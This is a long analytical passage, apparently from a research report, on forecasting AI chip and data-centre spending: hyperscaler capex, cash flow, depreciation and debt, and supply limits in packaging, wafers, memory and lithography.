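Estimating how much more hardware the companies will buy requires knowing memory's share of their capex. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put this share at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. Under TrendForce's spending forecasts at the time, nine companies would spend about $940 billion on memory that year, while Gartner (2026) expects the whole world to spend $1,076 billion, including the memory in phones and personal computers. TrendForce's shares also imply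 that the nine companies would spend 9% less on everything else in 2027 than in 2026, in the middle of a building boom. In October, TrendForce's *AI Server / Data Center* listed a report with the less precise figure of "60%+".

A quarter is a more plausible estimate of memory's share of capex in 2026. Bernstein estimates that memory and storage make up about 35% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack, and servers seem to account for up to three-quarters of capex. TrendForce thinks contract prices for high-bandwidth memory could rise by 70–140% in 2027. If all memory prices rose by 70% and other prices stayed the same, a company that spends a quarter of its capex on memory would pay 17.5% more for the same equipment. If it increased its spending by 60%, it would then get 36% more hardware. With memory at 47% of capex, it would get only 20% more. Computing power could still grow much faster than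 the amount of hardware, because newer chips are more powerful.

TrendForce suggests that buyers could respond to expensive memory by raising their budgets again or ordering systems with less memory in each. Higher memory prices might therefore lead to higher capex or weaker systems, but not necessarily to fewer chips.

Higher prices explain only part of recent growth. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that Dell's AI server revenue doubled in the quarter to July, mainly because Dell sold more units. But according to IDC, revenue from servers of all kinds is still growing much faster than unit sales.

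### Why the forecasts have been too low

TrendForce has repeatedly raised its forecast for growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast growth of about 24%, and a year later TrendForce forecast 106%.

| Date of forecast | Companies | 2026 capex | Growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over $520 billion | about 24% |
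| November 2025 | 8 | over $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | over $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | about $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | $887 billion | about 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

TrendForce added ByteDance to its total in May, which exaggerates the rise in its dollar forecasts. The growth rates are a fairer comparison, and they imply that TrendForce's forecast for 2026 spending, relative to 2025, rose by two-thirds in twelve months.

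Stock analysts have made even larger revisions. Barron's, in an article carried by Mint, found that their consensus estimates of capex for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% across the five American companies since the first estimates. The rise for a typical year in the past decade was 33%.

| Company | Increase in the fiscal 2027 estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% (from $82 billion to $301 billion) |
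| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

The average gives Oracle the same weight as Amazon, so it doesn't show how much analysts underestimated total spending. Microsoft's revision may be smaller partly because its fiscal 2027 began in July 2026 and so leaves out the second half of 2027. Even so, the consensus for every company had risen more than in any other year of at least the past decade.

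Part of the explanation is that companies usually give figures for only one year at a time, so analysts have to guess the following year's spending, and the safe guess is that growth will slow. Alphabet's spending plan for 2026, released in February, exceeded analysts' estimates. Companies also have some reason to reveal large increases gradually, since investors often react badly to such increases. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its plan in July.

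Analysts have their own reasons for caution, since they will look foolish if they forecast far more spending than everyone else and are wrong, but probably won't if the rest of the market made the same mistake. This encourages them to stay near the consensus and move with it when companies publish new plans. Beth Kindig, an analyst at the I/O Fund, called the first estimates for 2026 "laughably low", and Goldman Sachs thought in August that the consensus for 2027 was still too conservative.

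Rising component prices caused a further error in capex forecasts, largely separate from how many chips companies wanted. A forecaster who correctly predicted every server purchase but assumed 2025 prices would still have underestimated capex.

Raising the latest consensus to correct for this record could make it less accurate, because a habit of assuming too little growth produces low forecasts only while spending is rising quickly. Suppose an analyst always predicts 50% growth and spending doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion and then to $400 billion. The forecasts for those two years, $150 billion and $300 billion, are both 25% too low. If spending then stays at $400 billion, the next forecast, $600 billion, is 50% too high. Adding a third to it, which would have corrected the first two forecasts, would give $800 billion, twice the actual figure.

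The five companies compete for the same customers and pay the same rising prices for memory, so their revisions aren't independent tests either. Analysts could overestimate all five at once, just as they have underestimated them.

In November, Ives predicted that capex growth would peak in 2027, having previously expected a peak in 2028 or 2029. TrendForce's figures imply that percentage growth will peak in 2026, although the annual increase in dollars will rise from about $490 billion in 2026 to $570 billion in 2027. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Total spending could keep growing even if one does, as the four companies' combined plans rose between the spring and October although Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $20 billion.

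## Forecasts that the money will run short

The capex forecasts for 2027 assume that the cloud companies can pay, which some analysts doubt. Spending is growing much faster than the cash these companies earn, and lenders may not cover the difference for long. AI services may also earn too little to pay for their chips before the chips become obsolete. If these analysts are right, chip orders will stop growing even though factories could make more.

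### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $542.9 billion, 29% more than a year earlier, but their capex doubled to $556.9 billion. Their combined free cash flow fell from a surplus of $143.5 billion to a deficit of $14 billion. According to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), this was the first deficit in data going back to 2011.

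The companies first found money by cutting share buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. That freed $68 billion, but they can't make a cut that size again.

Most forecasters expect the deficits to continue. Citi expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to each have negative free cash flow in 2027 and 2028, according to TradingPedia, though it considers this a deliberate strategy rather than a sign of distress. 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects deficits in 2026 and 2027 for the five companies and SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029. Analysts also widened the projected gap after the October results, raising their capex estimates for fiscal 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion but their operating cash flow estimates by only $102 billion, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026).

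These deficits threaten spending growth more than the current level of spending. 董 reports in *AI“资本局* that Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers to spend over $1.2 trillion in 2027 and bring in about $1 trillion. If they could raise no outside money and paid around $50 billion in dividends, they could still spend about $950 billion, which is 19% more than the $799 billion that analysts expected the five to spend in 2026.

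The companies behind that total differ widely, though. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the September quarter, while Amazon had a deficit of $42.4 billion over twelve months. S&P expects a $71 billion deficit at Meta in 2027 and has lowered the outlook for its credit rating, a judgement that Meta disputes. Some of the operating cash also comes from AI labs that pay their cloud bills with investors' money, so it would shrink if those investors stopped funding the labs.

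### What one year's spending costs

Companies don't count a server as an expense when they buy it. They spread its cost over the years they expect to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. Suppose that companies spend $1.5 trillion in 2027, with 60% going on equipment that they write off over five years and 40% on buildings that they write off over twenty:

- Equipment: $900 billion ÷ 5 = $180 billion a year
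- Buildings: $600 billion ÷ 20 = $30 billion a year
- Total: $210 billion a year

If the equipment lasts only three years, its annual charge rises to $300 billion and the total to $330 billion. The life of the buildings matters far less, since extending it from 20 to 25 years lowers the total by only $6 billion a year.

As far as outsiders can tell, the best-known AI companies don't yet earn this much. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two 2026 figures are unconfirmed. Together they total about $135 billion, which is 64% of the charge if the equipment lasts five years and 41% if it lasts three.

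The comparison omits some of the cloud companies' income, because they also rent chips to thousands of other customers and use them to sell advertising. Citi expects Google's cloud platform alone to bring in $190 billion in 2027, about $62 billion of it from TPUs. (Adding this to the labs' revenue would count some money twice, because the labs pay much of their revenue to cloud companies.) The comparison also understates the cloud companies' costs, because the $210 billion excludes electricity, staff and interest and covers only one year's purchases. On TrendForce's figures, nine large cloud companies will spend about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2027. At the same rates, that implies a charge of around $410 billion a year, three times the labs' combined revenue.

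Rapid revenue growth is the best argument against these forecasts. If the reports are right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in about nine months. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, said in a Barron's article carried by Mint that the labs' growth already shows that people will pay for AI. She considers the risk in the data centres now under construction ordinary for the stock market. But she was talking about money already invested. The labs would have to triple their revenue again just to match the depreciation on three years of spending, and each further year of capex growth raises that target.

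### Debt and other promises

Companies also commit to future payments that don't yet count as debt, such as leases on unfinished data centres and contracts for undelivered equipment. According to Moody's figures in Key4biz, the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026 and $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly outside it. About $1 trillion of the commitments was for leases that hadn't begun, up from $662 billion in a February Moody's report cited by Fortune (2026). Yeni Akit, a Turkish newspaper that doesn't name its source, puts the obligations of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $2.3 trillion, more than four times the level a year earlier.

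Morgan Stanley's breakdown of leases that haven't begun shows who is most exposed:

| Company | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329 billion |
| Meta | $279 billion |
| Oracle | $261 billion |
| Amazon | $137 billion |
| Alphabet | $85 billion |

Oracle has promised to pay about as much rent as Meta, a much larger company, so investors charge Oracle higher interest. Its ten-year bonds yield 6.9% and its thirty-year bonds 7.9%.

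Purchase commitments become capex when the equipment arrives, so adding them to a capex forecast counts the same money twice. Lease commitments are spread over many years. For example, $1 trillion of rent over 15 years is about $67 billion a year.

Commitments make near-term spending more certain because companies can't easily back out of them. But a company short of cash would then have to cut purchases it hadn't yet committed to. It would still owe rent on its buildings, so it would probably cut servers for 2028 and later. Chip orders could therefore fall more sharply than total capex.

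Accounting changes make the strain harder to see. Microsoft recently extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, which moved many leases into a category that it leaves out of capex. Morgan Stanley points out that this lowers Microsoft's reported capex and raises its reported free cash flow without changing what it owes. The change may also explain part of the cut in Microsoft's spending plan since the spring.

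Neoclouds are more fragile than hyperscalers because they borrow most of what they spend. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds. But IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) quotes a warning from Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, that "a large revenue backlog is not cash". Neoclouds have to build the capacity before customers pay for it, and they may never deliver it if lenders pull back.

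### If a guaranteed customer fails

Nvidia is helping its customers borrow. Tom's Hardware reports that, as of October 2026, Nvidia's guarantees could require it to pay up to $118 billion. Of this, $105 billion supports a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building for OpenAI to rent for 20 years. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) says that Nvidia had reportedly considered guaranteeing $250 billion, and that its shares fell 5% on the news.

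Avcioglu (2026) sets out the terms in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It then pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers. If the minimum for one building were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise wouldn't be worth much if OpenAI were insolvent.

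Press accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) says that it protects the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, says that it also covers part of the rent and power payments. Avcioglu's account of the filing partly reconciles the two, because it says that missed rent triggers the guarantee but the amount depends on what the building is worth to somebody else.

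Nvidia could afford the $118 billion loss, which is less than two quarters' profit at the October quarter's net income of $65.3 billion. Peddie reports in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* that the Ohio guarantee also takes effect in phases, starting in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

The orders matter more to Nvidia than the guarantee. Nvidia's Colette Kress said that each generation of equipment at the Ohio site could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150–200 billion in revenue. The guarantee protects only the owner of the buildings, not those sales. If OpenAI failed while chips were scarce, another company would probably take over the site and order GPUs for it, so Nvidia's shipments would barely change and the guarantee would cost it little. In a slump, there might be no new tenant. Nvidia would then have to pay out on the guarantee just as it lost the orders,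 and OpenAI's used chips would compete with its new ones.

The AI labs that Nvidia helps to finance account for about a quarter ($185 billion) of the $741 billion in revenue forecast for Nvidia in fiscal 2028. If those labs bought half as much as planned and no other customers took their place, revenue would be about $648 billion. That would still be 53% more than in fiscal 2027, so a crisis confined to the labs wouldn't stop Nvidia from growing that year.

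A shortfall might not stay confined to the labs. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading labs and is working with large investment firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, Fortune reports. Nvidia and Broadcom have also announced financing companies that will issue bonds, buy chips and lease them to labs without a credit rating. If a lab defaults and the leased chips don't sell for enough to repay the bondholders, the chip maker covers the difference. Huang said the Ohio deal wasn't "circular financing", and the rent does come from OpenAI's customers and investors as well as from Nvidia. But Raveni worries that losses could hit chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders at the same time, and these arrangements make that more likely.

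Customers taking longer to pay would be an early sign of trouble. A copy of Nvidia's July filing on OpenCapital shows that customers owed the company $63.1 billion, up from $38.5 billion in January. Based on each quarter's revenue, the amount owed rose from about 51 days of sales to about 60. This is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia may just have shipped more near the end of the quarter.

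### How long chips keep their value

The difference between $210 billion and $330 billion a year comes entirely from how long the equipment lasts. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming that equipment with a product cycle of two to three years would last longer than that. Nvidia replied on its earnings call that month that GPUs it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. The companies that buy the equipment also disagree with one another. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half.

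Both sides can be right about the facts, because a chip can keep working long after its rental price has collapsed. Today's shortage props up the value of old chips, since customers who can't get new ones will rent whatever is available, but that would change if supply caught up. Scarce electricity, by contrast, gives companies a reason to replace chips that still work. A Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the computing power of a Blackwell rack but draws only 1.5 times the electricity, so a company that couldn't get more electricity could raise its computing power 2.3-fold by replacing its Blackwells.

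Short chip lifespans hurt owners but not necessarily chip sales. To keep the same number running, owners must replace a third of their chips each year if chips last three years, compared with a fifth if they last five. Sales could suffer, though, if owners who have lost money on one generation of chips can't borrow to buy the next.

Meta's depreciation on servers and network equipment grew by 54% in the first nine months of 2026, to $14.3 billion. It had another $89.5 billion of unfinished assets, mainly data centres, that it hadn't started to depreciate.

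### Railways and telecoms

Investors have overbuilt new infrastructure before. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, told Barron's that the nineteenth-century railway boom and the dot-com boom were "useful bubbles". Many investors lost money, but society got railways and communications networks sooner than it otherwise would have.

The same could happen with AI. If a data-centre company goes bankrupt, its chips will still work, and its creditors can sell them to someone who pays much less for them and can therefore rent them out cheaply. But rails and optical fibre last for decades, while most AI spending goes on equipment that will be out of date within several years. In the example above, a crash would leave $600 billion of long-lived buildings and power equipment and $900 billion of chips and servers that lose their value quickly.

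Equipment makers can suffer even when a bubble leaves something useful behind. Internet traffic kept growing after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, but sales of network equipment collapsed because carriers had already built more than they needed. Some equipment makers had lent their customers the money to buy from them, and lost the loans as well as the orders. Chip shipments could likewise fall short of forecasts even if people used AI more every year.

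The AI build-out has so far differed from the carriers' in two important ways. The carriers borrowed heavily, whereas S&P's researchers note that operating cash flow has paid for most of the AI build-out. This is becoming less true, as the five companies' capex is now expected to take all of their operating cash flow through fiscal 2028. The carriers also laid a lot of fibre that nobody used, while AI chips are in short supply. Nvidia says that compute, not demand, limits the labs' growth, and Moody's reports that customers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. The chips in use are better evidence of demand than the bookings, since a shortage inflates orders.

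### When the slowdown might come

JPMorgan's forecast is the most specific. The bank expects AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. Its strategists predict that at some point in late 2027 or early 2028, the outlook for the next quarter's spending will be "basically flat".

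The bank expects AI companies to issue $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and to raise roughly another $95 billion in riskier loans and securitized debt. It thinks debt markets are close to their limit at that scale, so hyperscalers would have to pay for more of the growth from their own cash. Since most projects raise their money early, a shortage of credit in 2027 would mainly affect construction in 2028. Nvidia could therefore meet its forecast for the year to January 2028 and still see orders flatten soon afterwards.

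JPMorgan expects spending to level off rather than crash. It forecasts that the industry will spend $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which equals its figure for 2027. Analysts' estimates for the five hyperscalers look similar. They total $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, with $799 billion in 2026 and an average of $1.25 trillion a year after that. Analysts have raised that total from $5.3 trillion in August, so it may still be too low.

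The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, but in AI progress rather than directly in spending. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons is the amount of computing power that further improvement requires. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that halving a model's remaining error on one measure takes a million times as much computing power. He also thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, mainly helps with tasks whose answers are easy to check.

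If Ord is right, each extra dollar will buy less and less improvement, and investors may stop funding it. But customers could keep buying more chips to run existing models even if new ones improved slowly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress needn't slow much. It estimates that better algorithms multiply effective computing power by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they would increase it tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Ord's forecast is therefore a reason to expect less demand for the largest training runs, but only weak evidence about total chip sales.

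### The arithmetic limit

Even if lenders and customers stay enthusiastic, spending can't grow at its current rate for long. The table shows what happens if the 60% growth TrendForce expects in 2027 continues. It assumes 2025 GDP of about $31 trillion in the United States and $117 trillion worldwide, growing by 4% and 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Spending | Share of American output | Share of world output |
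|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 4% | 1% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 7% | 2% |
| 2029 | $3.8 trillion | 11% | 3% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 16% | 4% |

Spending of $6.1 trillion isn't impossible, but that single year's purchases would add about $860 billion a year in depreciation. If spending kept growing 60% a year, it would reach $64 trillion by 2035, more than the output of the United States. That growth must therefore end well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

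The calculation doesn't show whether growth will slow in 2028 or 2031, or how high spending will be when it does. In November 2025 Nvidia's executives forecast industry-wide AI infrastructure spending of $3–4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025). Reaching that level from $1.5 trillion in 2027 would take growth of only 26–39% a year. Nvidia's forecast and JPMorgan's both imply a sharp slowdown from 60% annual growth, but they differ by a factor of two to three on industry spending on chips and data centres in 2030.

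## Forecasts from factory capacity: packaging, wafers and memory

Factories can't make more chips than their equipment allows, however much buyers can pay, and new equipment takes months or years to arrive. A forecaster can therefore estimate how many accelerators the factories could produce without relying on buyers' plans. This estimate is an upper limit, but actual shipments should be close to it as long as demand exceeds supply.

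### From packaging wafers to Hoppers

The best worked example is *Artificial intelligence* (De Vries-Gao, 2025), another Joule commentary by the researcher whose 2023 electricity figure relied on Rakesh's server forecast. It estimates how many accelerators TSMC could have packaged in 2023 and 2024. De Vries-Gao started from TSMC's CoWoS capacity because all the leading accelerators used CoWoS and analysts broadly agreed on how much capacity TSMC had. He assumed that TSMC used all of it because the company said demand exceeded supply.

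In the version of CoWoS that Hopper uses, the processor and memory sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC prints interposers on 300-millimetre wafers, so the size of the interposer determines how many packages a wafer can yield. For 2024 the calculation runs as follows:

- TSMC's CoWoS capacity: 327,400 wafers, up from 126,500 in 2023
- Nvidia's share: 48%, or about 158,000 wafers
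- Minus 43,000 wafers for Blackwell, which uses another version of CoWoS: about 115,000 wafers
- At 29 Hoppers per wafer: about 3.34 million Hoppers

He assumed that TSMC wasted no wafers, which is a small error because analysts put the yield above 99%. The number of Blackwell chips per wafer was harder to estimate. Morgan Stanley put it at 14, but he assumed only seven because of production problems.

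The table compares his results with estimates from Epoch AI, in millions of chips and including those made for China.

| Nvidia chips | De Vries-Gao | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere, 2023 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Hopper, 2023 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Hopper, 2024 | 3.34 | 3.63 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 5.21 | 5.13 |

The totals differ by only 2%, even though Epoch AI started from revenue and prices rather than wafers. The methods may not be fully independent, since analysts could have used Nvidia's sales to estimate its share of CoWoS. The individual rows match less well. De Vries-Gao split Nvidia's 2023 wafers equally between Ampere and Hopper, but Epoch AI's figures imply that 78% of the chips were Hoppers. His total is also too high for 2023 and too low for 2024, which would make sense if Nvidia sold some chips the year after TSMC packaged them.

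De Vries-Gao's figure for 2024 is 8% below the 3.63 million Hopper chips that Epoch AI lists, which are 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s, the Hopper for China. The H20s should be included because they take up packaging capacity like any other Hopper. Without them, De Vries-Gao's figure is 25% above Epoch AI's.

His chip count is a poor measure of computing power, though, because an H20 is only about 15% as fast as an H100. The 3.63 million Hoppers in Epoch AI's figures are equivalent to 2.82 million H100s.

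### The power estimate

De Vries-Gao then multiplied the number of chips by the maximum power each can draw, which gave 3.8 GW for Nvidia and AMD. These two companies used 57% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity over the two years, so he scaled the figure up to 6.7 GW to cover everyone else. Complete systems draw at least 79% more than the accelerators inside them, which raised the two figures to 6.8 and 12.0 GW. Finally, he assumed that systems run at 65% of maximum power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 20%.

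This gave 5.3–9.4 GW for all the systems made in 2023 and 2024, or 46–82 TWh over a full year. At the top of the range, AI systems would use a fifth as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2024.

The top of the range is probably too high. It assumes that other companies' chips draw as much power per packaging wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's, and so draw 2.9 GW in total. Epoch AI's table implies only about 0.95 GW for Google's TPUs in those years and 0.25 GW for Amazon's Trainium2. With those figures, the total for all systems would be around 7 GW, or somewhat more if Amazon's older chips are included.

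### Packaging capacity from 2026 to 2028

Analysts now usually quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) gives just over 30,000 for 2024, 70,000 for 2025 and more than 130,000 for the end of 2026. It also gives a 2027 target of about 200,000, which suppliers regard as a minimum. Optimists expect 240,000–260,000 by the end of that year. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), TSMC won't reach 260,000 until 2028.

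TSMC publishes growth rates instead of wafer counts. According to TrendForce, the company said at a symposium in May 2026 that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. Growth of 80% a year is about a 19-fold increase over five years.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated this expansion. The table shows how estimates of monthly capacity for 2026 changed:

| Forecast | Wafers per month in 2026 |
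|---|---|
| Chen and Shen, in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* | 70,000–80,000 |
| TechSpot, 2024 | 140,000–150,000 |
| TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) | 90,000 |
| TSMC's original plan, according to 东方财富网 | 110,000 |
| Latest estimate, July 2026 | over 130,000 |

In February 2025, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* forecast that TSMC would reach 150,000 wafers a month only in 2028 or 2029. TSMC now seems likely to pass that level in 2027. Packaging is the easiest of the limits to relax, because equipment arrives in only seven to nine months, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). It is also cheap. TSMC spends 10–20% of its capex on packaging, testing and the masks it uses to print chips, and 70–80% on advanced chip production,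 according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

These estimates make it possible to repeat de Vries-Gao's calculation for later years. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers during 2026, TSMC can package about 1.2 million wafers that year. If capacity then rises steadily to 200,000–260,000 by the end of 2027, TSMC can package 2.0–2.3 million wafers that year. DIGITIMES's forecasts of 15.8 million accelerators worldwide in 2026 and 26 million in 2027 would require about 13 packages per wafer in 2026 and 11–13 in 2027. The forecasts look feasible, although this check is rough because Huawei's chips don't use TSMC's packaging and some CoWoS wafers go into other products.

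Nvidia appears to have more packaging capacity than its forecast shipments require. With 48% of the wafers, it would need only eight or nine GPUs from each wafer to ship the 8.6 million GPUs that DIGITIMES expects in 2027. Either Rubin packages are much larger than Blackwell's, Nvidia's share of CoWoS is falling, or something other than packaging limits its output.

The number of packages per wafer is also the easiest part of the method to get wrong. Chip designers measure package size in reticles. One reticle, about 858 square millimetres, is the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC is now making packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. If we ignore waste around the edge, a wafer has room for 15 packages of 5.5 reticles, eight of 9.5 or five of 14. Anyone who still assumed 14 packages per wafer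 in 2028 could overestimate shipments of the largest packages nearly threefold.

Counting processor dies instead of packages largely avoids this problem. A wafer yields 29 Hopper packages with one die each or 14 Blackwell packages with two, so the number of dies per wafer hardly changed between the generations. The largest future packages should hold around ten dies.

A forecast based only on TSMC will also miss a growing number of chips. Other packaging companies could add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports an estimate that Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, will provide the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028.

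In June, TrendForce reported that some investors expected the CoWoS shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026 and to shrink further in 2027. A month later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In mid-2023 TSMC had expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, but by then it still couldn't meet customers' needs.

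### Leading-edge wafers

The processor dies come from TSMC's most advanced production lines, which are much harder to expand. In January 2026 TSMC said that the supply of wafers from these lines, rather than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers in 2026 to be 11 times the 2022 level, which implies average growth of 82% a year.

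A new chip factory generally takes three to five years to go from a decision to full production. The company has to build the factory and its clean rooms, install and test the machines, and then raise output gradually while it reduces defects. Companies therefore decided years ago to build most of the factories that will increase supply in 2027.

TSMC is adding several 3-nanometre plants (a smaller number of nanometres means a newer process). According to *台积电法说会* (张雅琦, 2026), one in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second new plant in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC announced the second Tainan plant only in October 2026, so it expects to start production there in less than two years. Building on an established site probably helps, and the plant need not reach full output by then.

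TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and by getting more wafers from existing lines. It expects capacity for its 2-nanometre process and the successor, A16, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold in two years.

TSMC's capital spending is the best early sign of later supply. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC kept its 2026 budget at $60–64 billion while raising its forecast for sales growth. For 2027, analysts expect an average of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts imply that spending will grow 21–45%, compared with the 75% revenue growth that Nvidia forecasts for roughly the same year. The growth rates needn't match, since Nvidia is also charging more per chip and most of TSMC's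 2027 spending will affect supply later.

TSMC has reason to be more cautious than its customers, because if AI demand collapses, Nvidia can stop ordering wafers but TSMC will still own the factories. It therefore checks its customers' forecasts against its own estimates and has sent teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres.

Even so, TSMC has underestimated demand. By July 2026 it needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. That month TSMC also said AI growth was stronger than it had expected, but gave no new growth rate. In October Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑栩彤's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). The dates of the new plants suggest the shortage will ease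 somewhat in 2027 and 2028 if customers stop raising their orders.

### High-bandwidth memory

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, while SK Hynix expects memory to remain in short supply through 2030.

SK Hynix has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one will sign long contracts at high prices. But construction times support its later date, since a new memory factory takes about as long to build as one of TSMC's. If memory makers approved new factories in 2026, after prices soared, much of the extra output would arrive between 2029 and 2031. The IEA's date is only a minimum, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other. A fall in demand could still end the shortage much earlier, as it has ended previous memory booms.

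Memory makers can increase the supply of HBM faster by making less ordinary memory, but a gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. HBM dies must also be stacked, which adds another step that can fail.

Manufacturers have less reason to switch from ordinary memory to HBM when ordinary memory is very expensive. TrendForce's *NVIDIA FY1Q27 AI Server Outlook* (2026) therefore predicts that the supply of HBM in 2027 will depend on contract prices. Part of the expected rise in HBM prices may be needed just to keep factories making it.

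### Lithography machines and substrates

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chipmaking processes need to print their finest circuits. Each machine takes a year or more to build and install, and ASML can't expand production quickly because it depends on specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss for mirrors. TSMC and the memory makers both need these machines, so building more memory factories could leave fewer machines for making processors.

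A shortage of new machines limits growth rather than current output, because the machines already in factories last for many years. TSMC said in October that equipment was in short supply, and it expects to spend much more on capex in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, so pressure on machine makers will probably last until at least 2028. TSMC doesn't plan to use the next generation of EUV machines until 2030, so they won't ease the shortage before then.

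The finished interposer, with its processor and memory, sits on a substrate, a board of many thin layers that connects it to the rest of the computer. A few Japanese companies supply most of the special insulating film and glass cloth used in these boards. Substrate plants are simpler than chip factories and typically take around two years to build, so investments approved now could ease a shortage by late 2028.

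Demand for substrate area will grow faster than the number of packages because the average package will need a larger substrate. TSMC's 9.5-reticle package needs one of 120 by 150 millimetres.

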